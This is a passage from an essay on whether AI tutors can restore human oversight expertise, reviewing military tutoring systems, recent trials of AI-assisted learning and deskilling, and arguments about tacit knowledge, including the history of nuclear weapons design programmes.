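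### Sherlock and the claim of four years in 25 hours

An older Air Force tutor called Sherlock inspired even bolder claims. It taught technicians to find faults in a complicated test station that the Air Force used to check electronic components from F-15 fighters. Parker's *Success in Tutoring Electronic Troubleshooting* describes a field test at two F-15 wings, where airmen spent an average of 20 hours on the tutor. Alan Lesgold of the University of Pittsburgh, who led the work, later equated 25 hours of practice with four years of experience on the job. Lesgold's *Improving Skills of Technicians and Other Middle-Level Skilled Workers* (2017) reports strong results both immediately and after six months, on real tasks and on simulations of unfamiliar equipment.

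Fletcher and Morrison give a narrower, more believable version of the claim. They write that on difficult, rare diagnostic tasks, 20 to 25 hours of tutoring produced about the same improvement as four years of work. If a fault appears twice a year, a technician will see it eight times in four years, while a tutor can present eight such faults in a week. The tutor can therefore replace years of waiting for rare problems, but the airmen would also have learned many things in those four years that nobody tested.

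The serious faults that overseers look for are often rare too. Practice on invented cases could make up for that, but it would not teach a bank examiner which of a bank's departments tend to be slow with documents, or whom to ask when they are.

The Digital Tutor's evaluators left open whether skills learned this quickly last, and Sherlock's six-month test suggests that they need not fade quickly. However, most of the evidence on Sherlock comes from people who built or sponsored it. Shute (1991) reviewed four tutors, including Sherlock, and found that all of them sped up learning without lowering the final standard. This makes the general result more credible but does not confirm the figure of four years.

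A Navy program for training sonar operators comes closer to inspection work, because operators listen for signals that nobody has pointed out to them, as an inspector looks for faults. Fletcher and Morrison cite a trial at sea in which two days of training on a laptop increased the area that a submarine could effectively search by a factor of 10.5. Area grows with the square of distance, so if the search area is roughly a circle, the operators were detecting targets a little over three times as far away. That is still a remarkable gain from two days of training, but sonar recordings can come with a known right answer, which many inspections lack.

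### Why others did not copy the Digital Tutor

The Digital Tutor was expensive. Matuschak writes in *DARPA Digital Tutor* that Acuitus, a California company, probably built it, and quotes an EdSurge article that puts government funding for the company's founder at more than $50 million. Some of that money may have gone to other work. The full course took over three years to build, counting from the start of the human-taught version in January 2009.

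The Digital Tutor was also expensive to run. The Navy's training command put the cost at $88,000 per student, against $56,000 for the traditional course. Robbins points out that this comparison ignores the value of having a sailor at work ten weeks sooner, which he estimates at about $10,000. Including it would shrink the gap to roughly $22,000. Fletcher and Morrison conclude instead that the classroom route costs 62% more per learner, because they add the cost of the seven years at sea that classroom graduates would supposedly need to catch up. The supervisors' ratings suggest that those graduates didn't need the extra years.

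Even a tutor that paid for itself would have been hard to fund. Fletcher and Morrison note that the money has to be spent up front, while the benefits arrive gradually and often go to a different part of the organisation. For example, a training school would pay for the tutor, but the ships would get the better technicians. Each new subject would also need its own experts, recordings and specialist programmers, and Robbins expects any major change to the existing course to require repeating much of this process. That is a serious drawback for regulators, whose rules change often.

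Matuschak finds the published details of the Digital Tutor's design "too scant to build on", and later papers on the tutor mostly repeat the 2014 report. The Navy meanwhile paid for another tutor for the same trade, which Ramachandran et al. (2018) describe as built within ordinary budgets and deadlines. When DARPA returned to adult learning in 2022, it offered $750,000 in prizes, according to Route Fifty's *Can AI Tutors Give the Nation’s Workforce a Competitive Edge?* (2022).

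Tutors of this kind don't have to cost tens of millions of dollars, though. Lesgold's group later built three for the chipmaker Intel, and the last cost about $70,000, although the group had years of practice by then. Programming has since become much cheaper, as Hsu's AI-written bank simulator shows, and language models can hold conversations that the Navy's developers had to engineer piece by piece. But finding experts and recording their teaching took half of the Digital Tutor's budget, so free programming would have cut its cost only by half.

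### Which oversight tasks such a tutor could teach

The Digital Tutor depended on living experts who could both do the work and teach it, and on faults whose repair anyone could verify, for example by checking whether the officer's email had arrived. These checks let the tutor give reliable feedback on every problem and let evaluators tell whether graduates had learned anything.

Some oversight tasks meet both conditions fairly well. An audit office can hide false invoices in a copy of a company's accounts and see whether a trainee finds them. A bank regulator can put a coding error into a risk model, and a drug regulator can alter the data behind an old application and ask which conclusions no longer hold. A trainee AI auditor could work on a model in which the instructor had planted a flaw. In each case the instructor knows the answer, and most agencies still employ people who could show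 a trainee how to look for it.

Planting faults does not work for questions with no known correct answer, such as whether a fine is proportionate. Instructors could ask several experienced officials and treat their shared opinion as correct, but the trainee would then learn to agree with them, which is useful only if they are right. Past cases help somewhat, because an instructor can ask a trainee to assess a bank that later failed. But a bank's survival also depends on luck and on wider crises, so a single outcome is a poor guide to whether an examiner judged well.

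Many real inspections mix the two kinds of work. In Hsu's example, a tutor could check whether the learner had found the weakness in the bank's risk model. It would have much more trouble checking whether she had read the risk manager's evasions correctly. A simulation could make this gradable by fixing in advance what the manager was hiding, but the result would depend on how closely the simulated evasions resembled a real person's.

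Agencies would also need a stock of realistic faults. The Navy had 20,000 requests for help because users notice when a computer stops working. An inspectorate's archive contains only the faults that somebody caught, so a tutor trained on it would give learners plenty of practice at finding what earlier inspectors had found but little or none at finding what they had missed. Planted faults can partly make up for this if some of the people designing them, such as former compliance officers or investigators, know how firms hide things.

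An agency can build a tutor this way only while it still has practitioners who can work unaided, and the security exercise shows what happens when even one good expert is missing. If the last examiners who can do so will retire in two years, a three-year project would finish too late. The agency would do better to record them teaching now, one learner at a time, and build the software afterwards.

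## Whether people tutored by language models can work without them

The sailors who took the Navy's final test could use their notes but not the Digital Tutor, so the test measured what they could do without it. A tutor built on a language model costs far less to make, but the model will also do the whole task for anyone who asks. Researchers have therefore had to test separately whether people who learn with such models can work without them, first with school pupils and more recently with programmers and lawyers.

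### Why scores earned with AI help mislead

A test taken without AI measures how well people perform once they no longer have its help. Work they did with AI doesn't measure this, because an inspector who lightly edits a good AI-drafted inspection report hands in the same report whether or not she could have written it herself.

In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) gave 124 American graduates logic puzzles that required putting six objects in the right order. The participants worked alone at the start and end. For 20 minutes in between, some could give up a fraction of a point to learn where one object belonged. When Wu and colleagues used speed in the middle period to predict final speed, they overestimated how fast people who had asked for help would be and underestimated those who hadn't. The errors were small, about 6% of average speed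 for those who had asked, but help had been available for only 20 minutes. An agency that rated its examiners on AI-assisted files could make the same mistake on a larger scale.

Students' practice scores can rise even when they learn less. In the best-known example, a randomised trial published in 2025, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues studied about 1,000 high-school students in Turkey. *AI Works in Education When It Makes Learning Harder, Not Easier* (Bailey, 2026) reports that students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 did much better on the practice problems but scored 17% worse once they lost the AI. The likely reason is that they asked for answers and copied them.

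People learn to solve problems largely by working through the steps. A student who copies a solution skips them and may not notice the loss. Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) point out in *Designing Against Deskilling* that a fluent explanation can make a learner feel she understands a method she has never applied, and that the Turkish students did not recognise their own decline. A survey asking staff whether an AI tool had taught them anything would therefore be a poor substitute for a test.

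### Adults who asked for answers

Adults, too, can do worse on their own after 15 minutes or less of AI help. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 354 Americans were given a series of fraction problems. Some had GPT-5 in a side panel for the first 12 problems and then lost it without warning for the last three. They solved 57% of those three and skipped 20%, while people who had worked alone throughout solved 74% and skipped 11%.

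That comparison was flawed because Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and someone who was bad at fractions could pass this check by asking the AI. A second experiment with 667 people screened everyone before the AI appeared. The gap in the final test shrank to six percentage points (71% against 77%), which was still statistically significant, but the difference in skipping was no longer significant.

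In the second experiment, 61% of the people with AI said they had used it mainly to get answers. This group solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as people who never had the AI. The people who asked for hints may have been more diligent, although the groups had done about equally well on the pretest.

Nobody's pay depended on getting the problems right, so an examiner inspecting a real bank would have more reason to persist. But a loss of persistence would be especially harmful in oversight, because an inspector who gives up early may write a report with no findings, which would look the same as a report on a firm with nothing to hide.

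Bad advice did not cause these losses, since Liu and colleagues had given GPT-5 the solution to every problem, and the helper in the logic puzzles was always right. So more accurate models would not solve the problem, and they could make it worse by taking over more of the work.

The trial closest to overseeing AI concerns programming. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 software developers to complete two tasks with an unfamiliar code library in at most 35 minutes. Half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took an unaided quiz that tested skills needed to check AI-written code: understanding the library's concepts, reading code and finding errors. According to *AI Coding Assistants May Hinder Skill Development* (2026), the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, with the largest gap on finding errors. The AI group wasn't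 significantly faster, partly because some people spent so long writing requests to the assistant.

Nearly all these developers had at least four years of coding experience, but that did not ensure they learned new material when they used AI. An experienced examiner who uses AI to complete her first file on an unfamiliar financial product might also learn little about the product.

Shen and Tamkin, working at Anthropic and its fellows programme, watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups by their pattern of use.

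| What the developer did with the AI | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Started with questions, then handed over the work | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 24 min | 86% |

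Each pattern had only about four people, so the exact scores mean little, but the developers who used the AI to understand the code did far better than those who used it to avoid understanding the code. Those who had the AI do their debugging were the slowest and scored lowest on the quiz. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because it ran into errors and had to resolve them.

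### When an ordinary chatbot helped

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) obtained a better result with ordinary ChatGPT. They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture, and write an essay about it. On an unaided test immediately afterwards, the students who could use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, though the difference was only marginally significant. Their unaided essays were also somewhat better.

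The difference may be partly due to how students used ChatGPT. Of those who used it, 61% had it explain things and did the writing themselves, while only 9% had it do the work for them. The 9% handed in essays 1.5 standard deviations better than those of students without AI. When they wrote without AI a week later, they had lost the whole advantage. This group was small, however, and its members had chosen to work that way.

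The other likely reason is that both groups spent about 33 minutes on the task, so students with AI used the time they saved on writing to read and search. Outside a laboratory, people can finish early instead. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), an analysis of records from the publisher McGraw Hill's learning platform, links generative AI to less study time on mathematics problems and less knowledge gained from them. Contractor and Reyes also cite research on Chinese secondary students in which AI lowered exam scores mainly among those who finished their homework fastest. Students who used AI but spent as long on homework as their classmates scored just as well as them.

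An agency that wants its staff to learn should therefore set fixed training hours, so that staff gain nothing by rushing through practice files. It should also expect staff to overestimate the benefits of AI at first. Students in the experiment who were not allowed to use AI guessed that it would have raised their scores on the later test by 25.5 points, more than six times the actual effect.

### Tutors that hold back the answer

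Bastani and colleagues also tested a version of GPT-4 that gave hints prepared by teachers instead of solutions, and it largely avoided the harm. But *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) points out that students who practised with it learned no more than students who practised without AI. A tutor like that would be safe for retraining examiners but would not speed up the retraining.

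Other tutors have done better. In 2025 Greg Kestin and colleagues reported that Harvard physics students learned more from an AI tutor designed around good teaching practice than from an active-learning class, in which students work on problems instead of just listening. Such classes are a demanding comparison because they are already better than most staff training. Contractor and Reyes caution that students in this trial could choose how long to spend, so the result doesn't show how much they learned per hour.

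Contractor and Reyes also found six experiments that gave people the same AI tool and steered some of them towards learning from it, such as through written guidance or a prompt that withheld answers. The steering raised later test scores in four of the six, by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. In one of the other two, written advice led students to paste fewer questions into the AI but did not raise their exam scores.

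Learners seem to benefit from trying a problem first and getting help when they go wrong. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), the LearnLM team at Google and the mathematics platform Eedi report a trial designed this way, with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five British schools. Pupils who got the first question of a unit wrong received either a written hint or a chat with a tutor. In some chats a human tutor wrote the messages, and in others LearnLM, a model trained for teaching, drafted them.

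The LearnLM team measured how often pupils went on to answer the first question on the next topic correctly, before getting any help with it. Pupils who had chatted with LearnLM did so 66.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% for those with a human tutor and 56.2% for those with a written hint. LearnLM's advantage over human tutors could be anywhere from −1.4 to +12.4 percentage points, so the two may be equally good. Its advantage over written hints is much more certain.

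In a trial of LearnLM, human tutors checked every message it drafted and approved about three quarters of them with at most a trivial change. They most often stepped in to adjust the pace, because pupils who already had the answer grew tired of more questions. They found only five factual errors in 3,617 drafts. These results are encouraging for an agency whose veterans can supervise an AI tutor, but the trial provides less evidence about novices who have nobody to supervise it.

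Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues tested help after mistakes on a larger scale, with more than 6,000 middle-school pupils in Tennessee. All reviewed mathematics on the same practice platform, but only some had an AI tutor that took them through a problem step by step. Some also had to get three questions in a row right before moving on, so that a pupil who used the tutor to get past one question would still have to answer the next one herself.

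The AI tutor slowed pupils down, so they completed about one question fewer in the first exercise, but they needed fewer attempts to reach a correct answer after a mistake. A week later, among pupils under the three-in-a-row rule, those with the AI tutor scored about three percentage points higher on what they had practised first. This gain was only marginally significant, but it was about as large as the effect of practising at all. The AI tutor made essentially no difference on material they had not practised.

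By itself, the three-in-a-row rule raised the share of pupils who reached three correct answers in a row by 28.7 percentage points but did not clearly improve their scores a week later. A training department that certified examiners after a run of correct practice answers might likewise certify many more people without making them more competent.

Maier and colleagues found a way to protect learning without withholding answers. In their experiment, 704 adults practised fractions, most with an assistant that offered guidance first and gave the full solution only on explicit request. Between problems, some of them saw a message describing how much help they had requested and what this meant for their skill. This feedback roughly halved the odds that they would ask for a full answer, and it raised the odds of getting a test question right without AI by about half. Someone who would otherwise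 have solved 70% of the test would solve about 78%.

Maier and colleagues also tried awarding ten points for a correct answer reached with little or no help and one point for an answer the assistant had supplied. They found no evidence that the points changed what people did or learned. An agency might therefore do better to show trainees how much they delegate than to reward them for delegating less.

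### Getting people to use the tutor

In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) followed 18 Tennessee middle schools for two years while pupils used Khan Academy's AI tutor, Khanmigo, in daily remedial mathematics sessions. Khanmigo was set up to coach pupils rather than give them answers. Achievement rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, about as much as other research had found for Khan Academy practice without AI.

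Nearly every pupil tried Khanmigo, but the typical pupil sent it a message on only a third of the days she practised. She used it in 17% of the exercise sessions in which she made a mistake, which is when a tutor ought to be most useful. Many messages were bare answers or clicks on a suggested prompt. The tutor achieved little in this trial, but pupils mostly ignored it, so the trial doesn't show how much they could learn by working with it properly.

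Younger children used AI tutors even less. *Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) reports two trials in American elementary schools. Nearly half of the pupils left to work alone on an AI reading platform never opened it, although they had scheduled time for it. Adding a person to encourage them increased use by only one to four minutes a week and did not improve their reading.

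Teachers in Sierra Leone got much more use out of an AI tutor by building their lessons around it. *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), a report by Google and its partner Fab AI, describes a trial with 1,763 pupils in 48 classrooms. In half of the classrooms, teachers used Guided Learning, a mode of Google's Gemini model that asks questions and explains in steps, in about two mathematics lessons a week. The teacher introduced the topic, pupils worked on it in pairs with Gemini, and the class discussed what they had learned. Only 2.1% of Gemini's messages gave a direct solution.

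After eight weeks of such lessons, these pupils were 0.258 standard deviations ahead, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th to about the 60th percentile. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.027 to 0.488, so the true effect could be almost nothing or nearly twice as large. The AEA RCT Registry lists 1,637 pupils at the final test and 1,423 in the panel with complete data, so some dropped out. An outside company wrote the tests, which reduces the risk that Google measured only what its product teaches. But the other classrooms had normal lessons, so the gain may come partly from the tablets, pair work and class discussion as well as the AI.

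AI can also help the teacher. SCALE Initiative's *Research Notes* describes a trial of Tutor CoPilot, which suggested replies to human tutors as they chatted with 1,000 elementary-school pupils. Pupils whose tutors had the tool were four percentage points more likely to master a topic, and the gain reached nine points with less experienced and lower-rated tutors. Tutors with the tool were also more likely to ask pupils to explain their thinking. A similar tool could suit an agency whose remaining veterans are good examiners but have never taught anyone.

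These gains are all far smaller than those the Digital Tutor's graduates made. Pupils spent at most a few hours a week with a language model, while the sailors spent six hours a day with their tutor for 16 weeks, so the trials don't show whether the difference comes mostly from the tutor or from the amount of practice.

### Most people use answer engines

Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026) accepts that AI could tutor people well but doubts that this will matter much in practice. Its author, a university professor, sees students asking for solutions and finished paragraphs, and argues that companies build their models to please these users because a chatbot that refused to answer a homework question would immediately lose the student to a competitor. On this view, the AI tutor is "a possible product" that few people use.

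The companies do now offer such products. Maier and colleagues list learning modes in ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude that guide users with questions. But users can switch to the ordinary mode at any time, and the low use of Khanmigo suggests that many people won't seek a tutor even when one is readily available. The objection seems right about students and workers who choose their own tools.

An employer, however, can decide how its trainees use a tutor. An agency can assign one, reserve hours for it, have a senior colleague discuss each case with the trainees afterwards, and test everyone without AI before letting them sign off a file. The Sierra Leone trial suggests that people will use a tutor a lot if someone organises the work around it. A bank regulator that already requires examiners to pass exams could add an unaided review of an unfamiliar file without changing much else.

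This reply has limits, because staff can open an ordinary chatbot on their phones, and Maier and colleagues cite evidence that withholding answers can discourage weaker learners and make them more dependent on the system. The agency's incentives may be a bigger obstacle. If it bought AI to clear a backlog, its managers will be reluctant to let people spend two days on a file that the assistant could finish in an hour. The unaided test protects against this only if failing it has consequences, such as more training before the examiner returns to live cases.

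### Professionals and people who once had the skill

Most of these trials taught young people settled material over a few weeks or less. Oversight bodies would be retraining adults, some of whom once knew the work, in tasks where the right answer may be disputed. Only a few trials resemble this situation, and none of the trials described here involved auditors, radiologists or inspectors.

The closest evidence comes from a randomised trial with about 100 upper-level law students, described in Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*. Some used AI to summarise a set of legal sources, and their summaries were 50% to 70% better than those of students who worked without it. All the students then analysed a client's problem without AI, and those who had used it earlier still did better. Daniel Schwarcz, who co-wrote the study, told Law360 that AI had helped these students understand the governing law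 (*In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*).

This result is welcome because much of oversight involves reading many documents and applying rules to them. But the client's problem drew on the same sources the students had just summarised, so the trial shows that AI helped them understand one case without showing whether they would do better on the next case without AI. An examiner may understand a bank better after AI has summarised its files without becoming better at reading another bank's files.

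In the last stage of the trial, everyone used AI to revise their memos. Weak drafts often improved, but some of the strong ones got worse. The students who had written strong drafts did not always recognise that the AI's changes were making their work worse, and overseers of AI would need to be able to spot such damage.

David Autor and colleagues ran a trial with practising patent lawyers. Their plan, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (Autor, 2025), was registered three days after the trial's start date. It proposed to recruit up to 350 junior and expert lawyers from firms that work for Google and give about two thirds of them an AI tool for drafting and criticising patents, which they would also use in their daily work. The lawyers would draft parts of a patent and correct two flawed samples, then do similar tasks three months later. Experts would score the results without knowing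 who had used AI. Contractor and Reyes report that senior lawyers who had used the tool later did better when working without it, but junior lawyers did not.

Perhaps the senior lawyers knew enough to see why the assistant's wording was better than theirs, while the juniors could only accept it. That would favour former practitioners who return to a task over the novices who replace them. The school trials don't settle whether stronger learners generally gain more. They did in Sierra Leone, but Bailey describes a five-month trial with more than 700 high-school students in which beginners gained most. All of those students had a chatbot tutor, and half also had an algorithm that chose problems at the right level of difficulty. That half scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a handwritten exam. Beginners may need a system to decide what they practise, which experts can do for themselves.

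The experiments with fractions may also be evidence about relearning. Most adults learned fractions at school and have hardly used them since, so the participants were probably reviving an old skill rather than acquiring a new one. If so, people who let AI do the problems lost some of the benefit of practice even though they had learned the skill before. Former practitioners would then need a tutor, rather than an assistant that gives them answers, as much as novices do.

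Working with fractions is very different from supervising banks, though, and both experiments tested people straight after practice. An agency could learn more by running its own small trial. It could take 40 examiners who have spent years approving AI drafts and retrain half with an AI tutor and half with old files and an experienced colleague, giving both groups the same number of hours. Three months later, all 40 would review the same new file alone.

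## Which kinds of judgement resist being written down

An AI tutor for examiners would also need their tacit knowledge, and a long-standing objection holds that some of it is impossible to codify.

### Knowing more than one can tell

This objection goes back to Michael Polanyi, who argued in *Tacit Knowing* (1962) that people know many things they cannot put into words. A cyclist keeps her balance without being able to explain how, and she may believe a wrong explanation. Polanyi thought recognising a face or a disease works in much the same way. Textbooks list the symptoms of each disease, but he considered this knowledge useless to medical students until they had learned to apply it at the bedside.

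In his explanation, a doctor who recognises a disease relies on many small clues while attending to the illness as a whole. If she concentrates on one clue, it looks different and no longer helps her recognise the disease. An interviewer who asks her to list her clues will therefore get an incomplete list, however willing she is to help.

Applied to oversight, the objection has three premises:

1. Experienced overseers rely on knowledge they have never put into words.
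2. Some of this knowledge is impossible to put into words.
3. A tutor can pass on only what somebody has put into words.

If all three are true, an AI tutor cannot fully restore oversight skill once the people who had it are gone.

The premise about tutors is the weakest, and some of Polanyi's own evidence counts against it. In an experiment he cites, Lazarus and McCleary showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects began to anticipate the shocks, but when asked which syllables preceded the shocks, they named the wrong ones. They had learned something from examples and prompt feedback that they could not state. A tutor could likewise train examiners on old files without explaining how to recognize a bad one, provided that somebody knows which files are bad.

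### Why knowledge stays unspoken

Whether a piece of knowledge could be put into words depends on why it hasn't been. Preston (2022) argues that Polanyi was wrong to see one common pattern in all his examples of tacit knowledge. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, the sociologist Harry Collins (2010) sorts such knowledge into three kinds: relational, somatic and collective.

Relational tacit knowledge is what people could say but haven't, because they are keeping a secret or don't realise that a newcomer needs to know it. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) describes how engineers in Iran could not understand why so many of their uranium centrifuges were destroying themselves. Technicians had assembled them with bare hands, and the traces of sweat were enough to unbalance a rotor turning more than 60,000 times a minute. The technicians needed only to be told to wear gloves. An inspectorate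 may have similar unwritten rules, such as always asking for the draft minutes of a board meeting because the final version leaves out the arguments.

Somatic tacit knowledge is bodily skill, such as balancing on a bicycle. A lift inspector might recognise a worn bearing from the vibration under her hand but be unable to describe the difference to a trainee. Engineers could still build a sensor to detect that vibration. *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (Dennis) gives the example of the polymerase chain reaction, a method for copying DNA. At first each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" to make it work, but laboratories now buy a machine for it.

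People acquire collective tacit knowledge by living in the community it belongs to. A cyclist needs it in traffic to know what other road users expect of her. Collins's *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* also gives the example of a master baker. Machines can do much of a baker's work, but deciding how far a loaf may fall short of perfect requires a sense of what other people would accept. Collins thinks that relational and somatic knowledge can in principle be made explicit, but that collective knowledge cannot "as far as we can foresee". He leaves open the possibility that someone will one day explain it.

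Auditors use judgement that is hard to write down in full when they decide whether an error in a company's accounts is material, meaning large or important enough to matter to the people who rely on those accounts. Many have used 5% of profit as a rough threshold. In 1999 the staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission warned them not to rely on it alone, and listed circumstances in which a smaller error could be material, such as when it turns a loss into a profit. This put some of the profession's judgement in writing. But an auditor must still decide whether a new case is enough like those on the list, and the right answer can change as investors start to care about other things.

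Turner (2013), in *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge*, doubts that a community can know anything beyond what its members know. He objects that Collins's evidence shows only that people learn through dealing with one another. If Turner is right, each experienced auditor has her own sense of what is material, and a trainee could learn much of it from a few of them. If Collins is right, the trainee needs to stay in touch with the profession as its standards change. The dispute matters less to an agency than to philosophers, because the trainee needs contact with practitioners on either view.

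Collins points out that the three kinds usually occur together and feel the same to someone who lacks them, which makes them hard to separate in practice. An examiner who says she "just knows" that something is wrong may be following a rule she could state if somebody asked the right question, or she may be mistaken. Police officers speak of the "copper's nose", a supposed ability to sense that something isn't right, which is the subject of doctoral research in the College of Policing's *'The copper's nose' project*. Some of it could be skill and some of it prejudice. An agency should test whether such hunches help find real faults before it spends money on preserving them.

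### How much experts leave out

Experts omit a lot when they explain their work. Practitioners of cognitive task analysis, the interviewing method that the Digital Tutor's developers used, often say that experts leave out about 70% of their decisions. One source for this figure is a 2014 study by Maura Sullivan and colleagues of three surgeons teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens an airway through the front of the neck. The researchers compared what the surgeons taught with a full list of steps drawn from structured interviews. On average, the surgeons left out 73% of the decisions and 51% of the actions.

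The 73% comes from only three surgeons and a list of five decisions, of which each surgeon left out 3.6 on average. That is too little data to apply the figure to bank examiners, but the surgeons left out a large share of every type of step. Structured questioning recovered some of the omissions, raising the share of all 46 steps that the surgeons described in interviews from 44% to 66%. Since one expert may mention what another forgets, an agency should interview several.

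These results support the premise that experts rely on knowledge they have not put into words, but they provide little evidence that any of it is impossible to express. Researchers can count a step as missing only if another expert, or the same one under questioning, eventually states it. Anything that no surgeon could articulate would also be missing from the full list, so the researchers would not know they had missed it.

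The knowledge that the interviews do recover is useful for teaching. A 2013 meta-analysis by Colby Tofel-Grehl and David Feldon found that training based on cognitive task analysis outperformed other training by an average of about 0.87 standard deviations.

Computer scientists had met the same difficulty in the 1970s and 1980s, when they built expert systems, programs that applied hundreds or thousands of if-then rules taken from interviews with specialists. Extracting the rules took so long that Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of the field, called it the bottleneck. Some of these systems nevertheless captured real judgement. MYCIN, a program developed at Stanford, recommended antibiotics for serious infections. In 1979, outside specialists assessed treatments for ten patients with meningitis without knowing which came from the program. They rated 65% of MYCIN's treatments acceptable, and none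 of the Stanford faculty members in the comparison scored higher.

Keeping the rules up to date could be harder than collecting them. The computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation used a system called XCON to check that customers' orders contained the right components. By 1987 it had more than 6,000 rules, and about half of them changed each year because the products changed. A regulator's rules also change, as do the tricks firms use to get round them. Language models don't need handwritten rules and may be able to infer some expert reasoning from past work, but what they infer can also go out of date.

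### When writing it down costs too much

In *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness* (2000), the economists Robin Cowan, Paul David and Dominique Foray argued that much knowledge stays tacit only because writing it down would cost more than it is worth. Somebody has to develop a vocabulary for it, write the document and keep it current. They also pointed out that a group may know its manual so well that nobody opens it any more. A visitor who saw the group working without it could wrongly conclude that the knowledge had never been written down.

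Suppose documenting how an inspectorate deals with one type of company takes 60 hours of veterans' time and saves each new inspector ten hours. If the inspectorate hires two people a year and the rules change after two years, the document saves only 40 hours, so a sensible manager won't commission it. If AI interviewing and drafting cut the work to 20 hours, she should, even though the knowledge itself is the same. She should also consider that all the veterans might leave, because her successors would then have to work the knowledge out from scratch.

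In *Why All This Fuss about Codified and Tacit Knowledge?* (2002), Björn Johnson, Edward Lorenz and Bengt-Åke Lundvall separated knowledge of facts and principles from knowing how to do something and knowing whom to ask. They argued that the last two are much harder to codify. A written account of a skill may help a learner without enabling her to perform it. They also doubted that codification is always progress, because people need tacit knowledge to use what others have written.

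The cost argument seems right about house rules and many of the steps that surgeons forget to mention, but it is less convincing about an examiner's ability to tell an evasive risk manager from a nervous one. However much the agency paid experts to describe the signs of evasion, a trainee would still need to question real managers before she could use the advice.

### Nuclear weapons as a craft that can lapse

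Nuclear weapons design is a much larger test of how far documents can replace experienced people. In a chapter first published in 1995 and reprinted in MacKenzie (1996), *Knowing Machines*, MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that the world could partly forget how to build these weapons. The general principles have been public for decades, but in their view designers also need tacit knowledge, which would die out if nobody designed or tested a weapon for about two generations. Later designers would then have to reinvent part of the craft.

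Some of the evidence comes from interviews with nearly fifty current and former members of nuclear weapons laboratories. Weapon designers used detailed computer models, but said they needed judgement to know which results to trust. One tried to put this judgement into a classified textbook and gave up. New designers took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to become fully trained, and by one estimate the United States had only about fifty good designers in the late 1980s. Inspection posed similar problems. To bond the metal parts of one warhead, workers had to remove all the oxide from the surface. The manufacturer tried several instruments to check this, but none matched the human eye at spotting when the metal turned shiny and then slightly hazy.

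Nuclear weapons designers had a motive to stress their need for judgement, because it was an argument against a ban on nuclear tests, which was then under discussion. MacKenzie and Spinardi reply that the minority who supported a ban didn't deny the role of tacit knowledge. Nor did the laboratories' computer specialists, who might have had an interest in claiming that their programs were enough.

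The other evidence is historical. The first plan for the Los Alamos laboratory, from 1942, allowed for 43 people. Within three years the laboratory had about 3,000 technical staff, partly because engineering problems that the physicists had thought simple turned out to be hard. If documents could convey what these people learned, later programmes should have been much faster. The table gives MacKenzie and Spinardi's approximate dates.

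| Programme | What it had from earlier programmes | Start to first test |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Nothing | 1942–1945 |
| Soviet Union | A detailed diagram and description of the American bomb | 1945–1949 |
| Britain | A manual written from memory, and scientists who had worked at Los Alamos | 1947–1952 |
| France | No known design to copy | 1955–1960 |
| China | General training and some scraps of Soviet design data | about 1955–1964 |

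The Soviet team got its description of the atomic bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs. Yuli Khariton, who led the design work, had to justify asking for 70 people, but eventually needed many times that number. His team had to repeat the Americans' calculations and experiments. The British had Fuchs himself for a time, along with other Los Alamos veterans, and still struggled with practical matters. They could not stop the shaped explosive charges from shrinking unevenly in their moulds, so they filled the gaps with PVC tape.

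These dates are weaker evidence than they look because each country also had to produce its own uranium or plutonium, and most had less money than the Americans, so nobody can tell how long the design work alone would have taken. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that the first tests abroad all seem to have succeeded, which counts against the idea that the skill is nearly impossible to acquire from a distance.

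The second American laboratory, Livermore, makes a better comparison because it could draw on existing stocks of nuclear material and on Los Alamos's documents. Its first two tests, in 1953, failed, and the first explosion was so weak that it left the test tower standing. But Livermore was trying a new kind of design, so the failures may have had more to do with that design than with missing know-how.

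Dennis concludes that a programme without tacit knowledge will probably fail more often at first, cost more and take longer, but won't necessarily stop. MacKenzie and Spinardi add three qualifications: people who know that a task is possible will persist with it, neighbouring trades such as civil nuclear power can supply some of the missing skill, and a cruder weapon might need less of it. All three have counterparts in oversight, since an agency that has lost its ability to review risk models would know that others can do it, could hire from accounting firms, and might start with simpler checks.

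MacKenzie also describes a voluntary pause in testing that began in 1958. Some senior staff left, and the younger designers came to trust their computer models more, despite having no new test results. After testing resumed, an experiment showed that they had badly underestimated how some weapons deteriorated with age.

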